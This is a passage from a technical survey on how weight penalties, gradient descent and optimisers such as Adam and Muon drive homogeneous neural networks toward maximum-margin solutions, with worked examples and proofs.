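With $r=2$, coming within 10% of the minimum guarantees a network of order 2 about one eleventh of the largest margin. At order 16, it guarantees about one twenty-first, and coming within a factor of 2 guarantees only 1/2,560. These figures include the theorem's factor of 10, which the sentence introducing the theorem leaves out.

In the paper's main application, a constant fraction of the largest margin is enough to prove that the regularised network outperforms a kernel method. Wei and colleagues construct data in which the label is +1 if the first coordinate is ±1 and the second is 0, and −1 if the roles are reversed. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random bits. Four ReLU neurons can give every example a margin of 1 with a squared norm of 8, so $\gamma^*$ is at least 1/8 however many noise coordinates there are. The guarantee therefore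 keeps the minimiser's margin above 1/80, which leads to a test error of order $\sqrt{d/N}$. With on the order of $d^2$ training examples, a kernel method whose features stay fixed at the network's random starting weights still misclassifies a constant fraction of new examples.

### How small the penalty must be

Theorem 4.1 gives the limit but no value of $\lambda$ at which the minimiser is close to it. A small calculation shows how far away the limit can be. Take a network of order 2, an exponential loss averaged over 100 examples, and a penalty of $\lambda s$, where $s$ is the squared norm. Compare two directions:

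- Direction A gives all 100 examples a normalised margin of 0.5.
- Direction B gives one example 0.4 and the other 99 examples 0.7.

A has the larger normalised margin, 0.5 against 0.4. The penalised losses along the two directions are

$$f_A(s)=e^{-0.5s}+\lambda s,\qquad f_B(s)=0.01\,e^{-0.4s}+0.99\,e^{-0.7s}+\lambda s.$$

Setting the derivative of $f_A$ to zero gives $s=2\log(0.5/\lambda)$ and a minimum of $2\lambda\,(1+\log(0.5/\lambda))$. At $\lambda=0.0001$ the squared norm is 17.0 and the minimum is 0.0019, of which 0.0002 is loss and 0.0017 is penalty. Solving numerically for B gives a squared norm of 13.0. The single hard example then contributes 0.00006 to the loss, the other 99 contribute 0.00011, and the penalty is 0.0013. B's total is 0.0015, which is lower than A's minimum even though B has the smaller margin.

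| $\lambda$ | Best $s$ for A | Best $s$ for B | Minimum for A, divided by $\lambda$ | Minimum for B, divided by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 17.0 | 13.0 | 19.0 | 14.7 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 26.2 | 21.4 | 28.2 | 23.6 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 35.5 | 32.3 | 37.5 | 34.8 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 44.7 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 53.9 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 57.8 |

The order changes between the last two rows. At such small $\lambda$ the 99 easy examples contribute almost nothing, so B's minimum is approximately $2.5\lambda\,(1+\log(0.004/\lambda))$. This equals A's minimum when $\log(1/\lambda)=23.8$, or $\lambda\approx4.5\times10^{-11}$. A has the lower penalised loss only when $\lambda$ is below that value.

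B has a lower loss than A up to a squared norm $s$ of about 46 because its one bad example has a weight of only 1/100 in the average. A's loss becomes lower once $0.01\,e^{-0.4s}$ overtakes $e^{-0.5s}$, which happens when $0.1s=\log100$. Nacson and colleagues prove in general that, for the exponential loss at any fixed norm, the weights with the lowest loss have a raw dataset margin at most $\log N$ below the best possible at that norm. In this example, the gap is very close to $\log 100$ just before A's loss becomes lower.

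With more data, the penalty must be smaller. If one example is hard and all the others are easy, the critical $\lambda$ in this calculation shrinks as $N^{-5}$. For 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, it is about $1.4\times10^{-24}$. The exponent 5 comes from $0.5/(0.5-0.4)$, so two directions with closer margins would need an even smaller penalty. Theorem C.2 also requires $\lambda$ to fall at least as fast as $N^{-5}$. With the constants its proof allows, $\lambda$ can be at most about $2\times10^{-11}$ for the 100 examples here, and the margin it guarantees, 0.05, is too small to rule out B.

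This happens because the loss has a slow tail. Support vector machines usually use the hinge loss, which falls linearly to zero at a margin of 1 and stays there. With the hinge loss, A would already have the lower penalised loss for every $\lambda$ below 0.0075. With the loss $1/m$, which fails the condition of Rosset and colleagues, B would have the lower loss at every norm (1.44/s against 2/s), so no penalty would be small enough to favour A.

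The calculation compares two directions chosen by hand, so it doesn't show how often a real network faces such a choice. But one mislabelled image among thousands of easy ones creates much the same conflict, and B may well be the better classifier. Rosset and colleagues doubted that taking the penalty to zero was best, since statistical intuition and some boosting experiments suggested that models with a nonzero penalty predict better.

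### Whether training meets the premises

The theorem is about global minimisers, but the penalised loss of a deep network is not convex, so training may not find one. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent comes close to a global minimum for two-layer networks of infinite width, in a time that grows polynomially with the accuracy required. Their noise amounts to restarting a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step, and their smoothness conditions exclude ReLU. They left finite networks to future work. The margin problem is also non-convex, which is why *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) works with first-order conditions. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) uses Theorem 4.1 to study maximum-margin networks in place of trained ones for modular arithmetic, and that step also assumes a global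 minimum.

Training with a penalty can more realistically reach a point where the gradient is zero. With an L2 penalty and $r=2$, this means

$$\theta=\frac{1}{2\lambda N}\sum_n\big(-\ell'(m_n)\big)\,\nabla m_n(\theta),$$

so the weights are a positive combination of the directions that raise each example's margin. *ImpMIA* (2025) points out that the first-order condition of the margin problem has the same structure. The coefficients differ, though. In the margin problem, only support vectors can have nonzero coefficients, whereas here every example has one, roughly proportional to $e^{-m_n}$. Along direction B at $\lambda=0.0001$, the 99 examples that are not support vectors together have twice the coefficient of the one that is.

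A model that adds the outputs of several bias-free networks of different depths, each with its own weights, is not homogeneous. To reach a large margin $m$, a network of order $L$ needs a squared norm proportional to $m^{2/L}$. For $m$ equal to a million, that is a million at order 2 but only a thousand at order 4, up to constants. Nacson and colleagues prove that, as the allowed norm grows, the best solution drops the shallowest network if the others can separate the data without it. A limit still exists, but it minimises the norm of one part of the model first and the norm of the rest second.

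Normalisation layers cause a more basic problem. Halving the weights just before such a layer reduces the penalty without changing the loss, so no setting of those weights can be a minimum. *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) makes this argument for weight normalisation, which divides each weight vector by its length. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) builds on earlier findings that weight decay in such networks changes the effective learning rate, which is how far each step turns the weights.

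### Penalties of ordinary size

At the penalty strengths used in practice, there is evidence that a weight penalty increases the margin, but not that it maximises the margin. Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 200 synthetic examples, starting from large random weights, with a penalty ($\lambda=0.0005$) and without one ($\lambda=0$). They averaged the results over 20 trials. Both versions fitted the data within 50 steps. After 20,000 steps, the penalised network had the larger normalised margin and the higher test accuracy.

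Part of this effect may come from the penalty shrinking the starting weights' contribution. At that experiment's learning rate of 0.1, the penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ shrinks the weights by 0.01% per step, so after 20,000 steps the contribution falls to 14% of its original size. At $\lambda=4.5\times10^{-11}$, reducing it even to 37% would take about 100 billion steps. A penalty small enough for the theorem can therefore be too small to have a noticeable effect within a realistic training run.

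This may be why margins can rise with a stronger penalty, although the theorem concerns penalties that shrink towards zero. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) reports such a rise in wide two-layer networks, along with better test accuracy, as weight decay increases through a moderate range. Too much decay lowers even the training accuracy. Training used Muon and applied the decay separately from the loss gradient, as in AdamW, so the theorem's objective only approximates the training. The paper also measures the 0.5th percentile of the margins, because rare outliers often dominate the minimum. If the example above were extended to 50,000 data points, with one hard point among them, this measure would rank B above A.

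*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) varied the penalty from 0.00001 to 0.0005 for a fully connected ReLU network trained on MNIST handwritten digits. It tracked neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's activations become nearly identical for images of the same class. At the three smaller values, the network reached the paper's threshold for collapse after 290 to 380 passes through the data, taking longer with weaker penalties, but at 0.0005 it never reached the threshold. The strength of an ordinary penalty can therefore change both the end state and the time needed to reach it, though the experiment did not measure margins.

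Even networks with the same penalised loss can generalise differently. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with residual connections, on small images with different initial learning rates, then lowered all the rates to the same value. Runs with the same $\lambda$ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. Only large initial rates gave the best results. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps by changing the course of training, because it stops the loss from shrinking toward zero and so maintains the random noise of small-batch updates. They argue that this noise moves the weights toward solutions that generalise better. The experiment doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, since nobody knows whether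 any of these runs came near a global minimum.

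## How gradient descent raises the margin without a penalty

Without a penalty, the loss has no minimum at finite weights, so we cannot work out where training leads by analysing minimisers. Lyu and Li instead studied how the weights move during training. They proved that once the training loss of a homogeneous network is low enough, gradient flow never lowers the smoothed margin, and raises it whenever the direction of the weight vector changes.

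### What the theorem assumes

The network must be homogeneous of some order $L$, and its output must depend on the weights regularly enough for the chain rule to hold. ReLU networks meet this second condition even though they are not differentiable everywhere. The loss must have an exponential tail, as the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses do. At some time $t_0$, the total loss must also be below 1 for the exponential loss, or below $\log 2\approx0.69$ for the other two.

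A total loss below the threshold guarantees perfect training accuracy. If the sum of the terms $e^{-m_n}$ is below 1, then each term is below 1 and each margin $m_n$ is positive. The reverse does not hold, because many small losses can add up to more than the threshold. With 50,000 examples, the average logistic loss must fall below 0.000014. In the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, the average loss was still about twice that value when training ended, long after the training error had reached zero. The theorem applies only after $t_0$ and assumes that training gets that far.

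These assumptions are weaker than those of Nacson and colleagues, who studied the same question independently. They assumed that the loss goes to zero and that the direction of the weights converges. Lyu and Li prove that the loss goes to zero, and they do not assume that the direction converges.

### Why turning raises the smoothed margin

Write $R=\|\theta\|$ for the norm of the weights and $u=\theta/R$ for their direction. For the exponential loss, the smoothed margin is then $\tilde\gamma=\log(1/\mathcal{L})/R^L$, at most $\log N/R^L$ below the normalised margin. Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity

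$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sum_n e^{-m_n}\,\nabla m_n .$$

The proof splits this velocity into a part along $u$, which changes only the norm, and a part perpendicular to $u$, which changes only the direction.

Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions gives the first part. Homogeneity means that $m_n(c\theta)=c^Lm_n(\theta)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives

$$\theta\cdot\nabla m_n=L\,m_n .$$

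For example, a ReLU neuron with input 1, input weight $w>0$ and output weight $a>0$ has margin $aw$. The gradient with respect to $(a,w)$ is $(w,a)$, and its inner product with $(a,w)$ is $2aw$, as the theorem requires for order 2. Taking the inner product of $\theta$ with the velocity now gives the growth of the norm:

$$R\,\frac{dR}{dt}=L\nu,\qquad \nu=\sum_n e^{-m_n}m_n .$$

Since $e^{-m_{\min}}\le\mathcal{L}$, every margin is at least $\log(1/\mathcal{L})$, so $\nu\ge\mathcal{L}\log(1/\mathcal{L})$. This lower bound is positive because the loss is below 1, so the norm grows at all times after $t_0$.

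Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. By Pythagoras's theorem,

$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt}=\Big(\frac{dR}{dt}\Big)^2+R^2\Big\|\frac{du}{dt}\Big\|^2 .$$

It remains to differentiate $\log\tilde\gamma=\log\log(1/\mathcal{L})-L\log R$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma=\frac{-d\mathcal{L}/dt}{\mathcal{L}\log(1/\mathcal{L})}-\frac{L}{R}\frac{dR}{dt}\;\ge\;\frac{-d\mathcal{L}/dt}{\nu}-\frac{L}{R}\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{R^2}{\nu}\Big\|\frac{du}{dt}\Big\|^2\ge0 .$$

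The last equality holds because $dR/dt=L\nu/R$, which makes $(dR/dt)^2/\nu$ cancel the term for the growing norm. Moving the weights along their current direction lowers the loss but also increases the divisor $R^L$, and at worst the two effects cancel. Moving them perpendicular to that direction lowers the loss without changing the norm, so the smoothed margin increases.

The smoothed margin can also rise when the direction of the weights barely changes. In the two-example linear problem from the first section, at $t=100$, about 99% of the weights' squared speed comes from movement along their current direction. The smoothed margin grows by 0.026% per unit of time, but the turning term in the inequality accounts for only 0.0024% per unit of time. The rest comes from slack in the bound on $\nu$. When several examples contribute to the loss, the smoothed margin rises even if the weights grow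 without turning, because the smoothing error shrinks as the norm grows.

The exact normalised margin has no such guarantee and can fall. Suppose training in the same problem starts at $w=(1,2)$, which already points in the maximum-margin direction. Both examples have margin 2, so the weights start to move in direction (2,1), as they did from zero, and away from the maximum-margin direction.

| Time $t$ | Normalised margin | Smoothed margin |
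|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 0.584 |
| 15 | 0.828 | 0.752 |
| 100 | 0.841 | 0.799 |
| limit | 0.894 | 0.894 |

The theorem limits such a fall. The normalised margin never lies below the smoothed margin, which never decreases, so after $t_0$ the normalised margin can fall at most $\log N/R(t_0)^L$ below its value at $t_0$. Here that limit is 0.31, and the actual fall is 0.07.

For the logistic and cross-entropy losses, $\log(1/\mathcal{L})$ is replaced by $-\log(e^{\mathcal{L}}-1)$, which is almost the same when the loss is small. Lyu and Li also prove that the smoothed form of the product-normalised margin never falls once the loss is small enough.

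### How fast the loss falls and the norm grows

Because the smoothed margin stays above its value $\tilde\gamma_0$ at $t_0$, the norm can't outrun the loss: $R^L$ is at most $\log(1/\mathcal{L})/\tilde\gamma_0$. Putting this into $dR/dt=L\nu/R$ and ignoring the turning part of the speed gives

$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt}\ge L^2\,\tilde\gamma_0^{\,2/L}\,\mathcal{L}^2\,\big(\log(1/\mathcal{L})\big)^{2-2/L}.$$

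The right side stays away from zero unless the loss approaches zero, so the loss cannot level off at a positive value. It goes to zero, which requires infinitely large margins and therefore an infinitely large norm. The gradient of each margin is at most a constant times $R^{L-1}$, and this gives an upper bound of the same form. Together the two bounds yield

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{t\,(\log t)^{2-2/L}}\right),\qquad \|\theta(t)\|=\Theta\!\left((\log t)^{1/L}\right),$$

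where $\Theta$ means that the two sides stay within constant factors of each other. For $L=1$ these are the rates of the linear theorem, $1/t$ and $\log t$.

In deeper networks, the loss falls slightly faster but the norm $R$ grows more slowly. Between $t=1{,}000$ and $t=1{,}000{,}000$, $\log t$ doubles. Ignoring constants, the norm of a linear model also doubles, but that of a three-layer network grows by only 26% and that of a 16-layer network by 4%. The raw margin doubles in all three cases because it is proportional to $R^L$.

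Training runs of realistic length end long before the limit. With 50,000 examples, $\log N$ is 10.8, so the bound guarantees that the smoothed margin is within 10% of the exact one only when the dataset margin reaches 108. If all the examples have about that margin, the total loss is roughly $10^{-42}$. 32-bit arithmetic loses precision for numbers below about $10^{-38}$, and a loss that falls only slightly faster than $1/t$ would not reach $10^{-42}$ in any feasible run with a fixed step size. The rates also do not describe how quickly the margin approaches its limit.

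### Which directions can be limits

The smoothed margin never decreases and cannot exceed the largest normalised margin that the architecture allows, so it converges. The smoothing error goes to zero, so the exact normalised margin converges to the same value. Lyu and Li's second main result is that every limit direction of the weights (a direction they approach arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times) is the direction of a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be optimal.

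To prove this, they measure training by $\log R$ instead of time. The main inequality becomes

$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{d\log R}\ge L\,\Big\|\frac{du}{d\log R}\Big\|^2 ,$$

and the length of $du/d\log R$ is the tangent of the angle between the weights and their velocity. The left side adds up to a finite total, while $\log R$ grows without bound, so the angle must become arbitrarily small at some late times. At those times the weights are nearly parallel to $\sum_n e^{-m_n}\nabla m_n$. This is a positive combination of the margins' gradients, and the examples with the smallest margins dominate it, so the weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions after rescaling. Lyu and Li then show that suitable sequences of such times lead to every limit direction.

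The same inequality gives a finite-time guarantee, but a very weak one. If the smoothed margin can at most double from its present value, the inequality guarantees only that the angle is below 10° at some moment by the time $R^L$ has grown by a factor of about 5 billion. Since $R^L$ grows like $\log t$, this would require raising the training time to roughly the 5-billionth power. The angle shrinks much faster than this in the two-example problem, where it is about 6° at $t=100$.

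### Whether the direction settles

The weights could keep moving among many limit directions. The inequality above bounds the sum of the squared turning rates, but not the total distance turned. If the turning rate were $1/s$ at $s=\log R$, for instance, the squares would have a finite sum, but the distance would grow without bound, like $\log s$.

Lyu and Li constructed an example in which this happens. It has three weights $(x,y,z)$ with norm $R$, and every training example has the same margin,

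$$m(x,y,z)=R^L\big(1-f(x/R,\;y/R)\big).$$

The function $f$ is a version of the "Mexican hat", a known counterexample in optimisation, with a valley that spirals outward. In polar coordinates, with radius $r$ and angle $\varphi$, a run that starts on the curve

$$\varphi=\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

stays on it. On this curve the normalised margin is $1-e^{-\varphi}$. At $r=0.9$ the margin is already 0.995, and the angle is still less than one full turn. By $r=0.99$ the angle has reached about eight turns, and as $r$ approaches 1 the turns continue without end. Each one shrinks the remaining gap to the maximum margin by a factor of 535. Every point on the limiting circle has the maximum margin of 1, so the margin converges but the direction doesn't. The function has derivatives of every order, so requiring a smoother network would not exclude such behaviour.

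Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that networks built from the usual homogeneous layers cannot spiral like this. The proof requires the network's output to be definable in an o-minimal structure that includes the exponential function. An o-minimal structure is a family of sets, closed under operations such as unions and projections, whose one-dimensional members consist of finitely many points and intervals. A definable function of one variable can therefore change sign only finitely many times. The Mexican hat is not definable in such a structure because it contains a sine wave that oscillates infinitely often as $r$ approaches 1. Networks built from any combination of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers meet the requirement.

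Under this condition, and with a total loss that starts below the threshold, the path of $\theta/\|\theta\|$ has finite length, so the direction converges. Let $\zeta$ be the length of the path so far and $a$ the limit of the smoothed margin. The proof finds an increasing function $\Psi$, with $\Psi(0)=0$, such that late in training

$$\frac{d\zeta}{dt}\le-c\,\frac{d}{dt}\Psi(a-\tilde\gamma)$$

for some constant $c$. Integrating this bounds all the turning still to come by $c\,\Psi(a-\tilde\gamma)$. In the spiral no such function can exist, since an infinite distance remains however small the gap in the margin is. Existing versions of this tool excluded either ReLU, because they needed analytic functions, or the exponential loss, because they needed functions that grow no faster than a polynomial. Ji and Telgarsky therefore had to rebuild part of the theory. Their proof does not give $\Psi$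 explicitly, so it yields no general rate of convergence, and they list rates as an open problem.

When the direction of the weights converges, the normalised margin of every training example also converges, including those far from the decision boundary. If the margins also have locally Lipschitz gradients, which excludes ReLU, the angle between the weights and their velocity converges to zero. Lyu and Li had shown only that it becomes small at selected times. The angle converges to zero even when the direction of the weights doesn't converge, as in the spiral, where the weights and their velocity rotate together.

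A network's predictions can keep changing after the training error reaches zero, even if its weights converge in direction. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 squared-ReLU neurons on points in the plane, and its decision boundary continued to change well after it had classified every point correctly. They also trained a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. This version had no biases, which made it homogeneous of order 5. The normalised margins of the individual examples levelled off, as they did in an ordinary DenseNet, which the theorem doesn't cover because it has biases and skip connections. Both runs used small random batches, which the theorem doesn't cover either, and step sizes that grew as the loss fell. Cai and colleagues later proved directional convergence under gradient flow for the near-homogeneous networks mentioned earlier,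 with the same rates for the loss and the norm.

### From gradient flow to finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, and a step of size $\eta$ can overshoot. If $s$ bounds the curvature of the loss along the step, the standard estimate is

$$\mathcal{L}(t+1)\le\mathcal{L}(t)-\eta\,(1-s\eta)\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(t)\|^2 .$$

For exponential-type losses, the curvature falls with the loss. Lyu and Li show that it is at most of the order of $\mathcal{L}$ times a power of $\log(1/\mathcal{L})$. With a fixed step size, the error term $s\eta$ therefore becomes negligible. The curvature of the smoothed margin also has to be controlled, and it isn't as the norm grows. Lyu and Li therefore replace the smoothed margin with a slightly smaller quantity $\hat\gamma$, designed to rise a little more slowly and so absorb the error of each step. They prove that $\hat\gamma$ never falls and that its ratio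 to the exact normalised margin approaches 1.

This version requires the network to be twice differentiable in its weights away from the origin. Networks with squared activations or powers of ReLU above 2 meet this condition, but ordinary ReLU networks do not. A finite step can move a ReLU neuron's input across zero, where the gradient jumps, and Lyu and Li knew of no estimate like the one above for that case.

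The step size must also be below a limit that depends on the network and on the weights at $t_0$. The rates stay the same if $t$ is the sum of the step sizes, so a million steps of size 0.01 count as $t=10{,}000$.

The largest step size that the theorem allows grows roughly like $1/\mathcal{L}$ as the loss falls, up to logarithmic factors. If gradient descent always takes the largest allowed step, the theorem's bounds on the gradient imply that $\log(1/\mathcal{L})$ grows like the square root of the number of steps. With a fixed step size, it grows only like the logarithm of that number. Lyu and Li used a more aggressive schedule of this kind in their experiments, which pushed the training loss below $10^{-800}$.

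*The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) extends the result on limit directions to non-smooth networks and to training on random batches. It proves that the directions converge to a set of critical points of the normalised margin, which satisfy a necessary condition for a maximum. The step size can be any fixed value as long as a stability assumption holds. Such methods usually need steps that shrink toward zero, but here each step turns the direction less and less even at a fixed step size. The turn is about the step size times the gradient divided by the norm of the weights, and during training the gradient vanishes and the norm grows.

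### Steps too large for the loss to fall steadily

Networks often train with steps large enough to make the loss oscillate. The sharpness of the loss, $\lambda$, is its largest curvature in any direction. A gradient descent step with step size $\eta$ multiplies a small displacement in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the displacement grows when $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, a theoretical paper from 2026, cites a 2021 observation that the sharpness first rises and then hovers near this threshold, a state known as the edge of stability.

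In *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) use the two-variable loss $e^{-x}y^2$ to explain how training can recover from such instability. Each step of gradient descent adds $\eta$ times the current loss to $x$ and multiplies $y$ by $1-2\eta e^{-x}$.

While $x$ is below $\log\eta$, the multiplier of $y$ is below −1, so $y$ changes sign at each step and grows. But a large $y$ also makes $x$ jump forward, and this lowers the curvature until $y$ shrinks again. Starting from $x=0$ and $y=0.1$ with $\eta=2$, the threshold is at $x=0.69$:

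| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.30 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.46 | −2.00 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3.33 | −0.14 | 0.0007 |

In the classification problems that Tarmoun and colleagues analyse, which are linear and have symmetric data, the maximum-margin direction corresponds to the $x$-axis of the toy loss. The weights still converge to it in direction, but large steps can leave a perpendicular component that persists for any feasible training time. In the toy loss, two steps with $\eta=10$ from the same start lead to $x\approx32.8$ and $y\approx32.5$, where the curvature is so low that each further step shrinks $y$ by about one part in $10^{13}$. In classification, the effect appears when the support vectors do not span all the directions in the data. Only the other examples can then correct the leftover component, and their contributions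 to the gradient shrink towards zero as their margins grow. Large steps can therefore make the loss fall faster but slow convergence to the maximum margin.

For deep networks, Cai and colleagues extend their results from gradient flow to gradient descent with steps of any size, under additional technical conditions. Their analysis also assumes that the loss is already small enough, so it does not show that large steps will reduce the loss to that level.

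## How the optimiser and the architecture change the result

The theorems so far cover plain gradient descent on networks that scale exactly. Most large networks use other optimisers, chiefly Adam and its variants, and contain parts that break exact scaling. A different optimiser usually changes the norm that divides the margin, while a different architecture can remove the single exponent $L$ used to define the normalised margin.

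### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent lowers the loss as fast as possible per unit of Euclidean distance. Steepest descent does the same for any chosen norm. Let $g$ be the gradient. Among all moves $u$ of norm one, the method picks the one with the most negative inner product $u\cdot g$, and multiplies it by the dual norm of the gradient, $\|g\|_*=\max_{\|u\|=1}u\cdot g$. Familiar methods correspond to particular norms:

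- The L2 norm gives gradient descent.
- The largest absolute weight gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient.
- The sum of absolute weights gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.
- The spectral norm of a weight matrix gives spectral descent. It writes the gradient matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition, and moves along $-UV^\top$, so that every direction in the gradient counts equally.

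In a linear model with two training examples, the choice of optimiser can change the direction in which the weights first move. Suppose the inputs are (1,2) with label +1 and (−4,−1) with label −1. Multiplying each input by its label gives (1,2) and (4,1). At zero weights and with the exponential loss, the negative gradient is the sum of these two vectors, (5,3). Gradient descent starts in that direction, sign descent in direction (1,1) and coordinate descent in direction (1,0).

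Gradient descent then turns toward (1,2), the support vector machine's solution. Sign descent never turns, because both components of the negative gradient stay positive. Coordinate descent raises $w_1$ alone until the two gradient components are equal, at $w_1=0.37$. It then raises both weights while keeping those components equal, which requires $3w_1-w_2=\log3$, so the direction approaches (1,3).

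| Direction of the weights | Margin / L2 norm | Margin / largest absolute weight | Margin / sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2), limit of gradient descent | **2.24** | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| (1,1), limit of sign descent | 2.12 | **3.00** | 1.50 |
| (1,3), limit of coordinate descent | 2.21 | 2.33 | **1.75** |

Each method approaches the solution with the largest margin for its own norm. The three solutions agree on the training data but disagree on some other inputs. For the input (3,−2), the limit of sign descent predicts +1 and the other two predict −1.

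### Why each method raises its own margin

Tsilivis and colleagues extended Lyu and Li's argument to steepest descent with infinitely small steps, for any norm and any homogeneous network that meets the same regularity condition. Their smoothed margin is $\log(1/\mathcal L)/\|\theta\|^L$, where the norm is the one that defines the descent method. This margin never decreases once the total exponential loss is below 1. Their proof is shorter than Lyu and Li's, which split the motion into a radial and a perpendicular part and so worked only for the L2 norm.

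Write $v$ for the velocity of the weights. The proof combines three facts:

- By the choice of $v$, the loss falls at the rate $\|v\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_*$.
- Euler's theorem gives $\theta\cdot(-\nabla\mathcal L)\ge L\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$, as before. By the definition of the dual norm, the left side is at most $\|\theta\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_*$.
- By the triangle inequality, $\|\theta\|$ grows no faster than $\|v\|$.

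Together they give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1{\mathcal L}=\frac{\|v\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_*}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}\;\ge\;\frac{L\,\|v\|}{\|\theta\|}\;\ge\;L\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|.$$

The difference between the two ends is the growth rate of the log of the smoothed margin, so the smoothed margin can't fall. The argument requires the same norm throughout, and a method can still lower the margin defined by a different norm. In the example, gradient descent turns the weights from the direction (5,3) through (1,1) to (1,2). The margin divided by the largest absolute weight rises from 2.2 to 3.0 at (1,1), then falls to 2.5.

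Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that every limit direction is the direction of a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem in the method's norm. An earlier version of the theorem required the square of the norm to be smooth, which excluded sign descent and coordinate descent. The version published in 2026 covers both. The theorem doesn't show that the direction converges, and for these two methods it gives no guarantee at any finite time.

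In the same work, Tsilivis and colleagues tested the ordering on networks with one hidden layer. They used a "teacher" network with few nonzero weights to label 250 random inputs, then trained a wider "student" network with 1,024 hidden neurons on them. On average over 20 runs, each method reached the largest margin in its own norm. Coordinate descent favours sparse weights, which suits a sparse teacher, and more of its runs generalised well. The late rise of the margin doesn't seem to be the reason, because when the researchers ran gradient descent up to perfect training accuracy and only then switched to coordinate descent, test accuracy improved far less than with coordinate descent from the start.

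### Signum, Muon and Adam

Practical optimisers usually use a running average of recent gradients, known as momentum, rather than the current gradient alone. Signum applies sign descent to this average, and Muon applies spectral descent to it, separately for each weight matrix. Adam also keeps a running average of the squared gradients and, for each weight, divides the first average by the square root of the second. When a weight's gradient stays constant, this ratio is +1 or −1, so Adam acts like sign descent.

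In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that momentum doesn't change the margin problem if the step size shrinks fast enough. The limit direction is a KKT point for the largest absolute weight under Signum and Adam, and for the largest spectral norm of any layer under Muon. (The analysis assumes that Muon computes $UV^\top$ exactly, whereas practical versions approximate it.)

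For a network of order $L$, the condition requires the step size $\eta(t)$ to shrink faster than $t^{1/L-1}$ while its sum still goes to infinity. When $L = 2$, this means shrinking faster than $1/\sqrt t$. The length of these optimisers' steps doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so a constant step size would let the norm grow in proportion to $t$ and the margins in proportion to $t^L$. For $L$ above 1, the gradient would then shrink by an ever larger factor within the span of the running average, and old gradients would dominate the average. Under the condition, the margins change less and less within that span, so the average and the current gradient eventually agree on every weight whose gradient is not negligible.

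The remaining assumptions are stronger than those for gradient descent. The network must be homogeneous and continuously differentiable in its weights, which allows squared ReLU but not ReLU. The direction of the weights must converge to a limit with a positive margin, and the steps must be infinitely small. For Adam, the running average of squared gradients must also cover at least as long a history as the running average of gradients, which is true with the usual settings, and the step size must never increase.

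Many people train the weight matrices with Muon and everything else with Adam. Gronich and Vardi show that this mixture has a margin problem of its own, with the norm

$$\|\theta\|=\max\Big\{\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_M}\max_k\|W_k\|_{\text{spectral}},\;\max_j|u_j|\Big\},$$

where $W_k$ are the matrices, $u$ holds the other weights, and $\eta_M$ and $\eta_A$ are the base step sizes of Muon and Adam. If Muon's step size is ten times Adam's, a matrix with spectral norm 10 costs no more than a single other weight of size 1. The ratio of the two step sizes, which practitioners usually tune for speed, therefore changes the problem that the limit solves.

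Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to sort 2,048 MNIST digits into even and odd until the loss reached $10^{-8}$, with ten runs per optimiser and a step size that shrank like $t^{-0.8}$. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. Signum and Adam reached the largest margins when normalised by the largest absolute weight, with Signum ahead of Adam. The ordering was the same for ReLU networks, although the condition the theorem uses in place of smoothness appeared to fail there. When a four-layer ReLU network was trained on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images of cats and aeroplanes, each optimiser also reached the largest margin in its own norm.

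To check that the direction of the weights converges, they compared it with the final direction and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout the second half of training. This is weak evidence because, with steps that shrink like $t^{-0.8}$, the second half of a run covers only about 13% of the total distance. Even if the weights moved in a straight line for the first half of the run and then turned at a right angle, the similarity would be close to 0.99.

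### Adam's stability constant and weight decay

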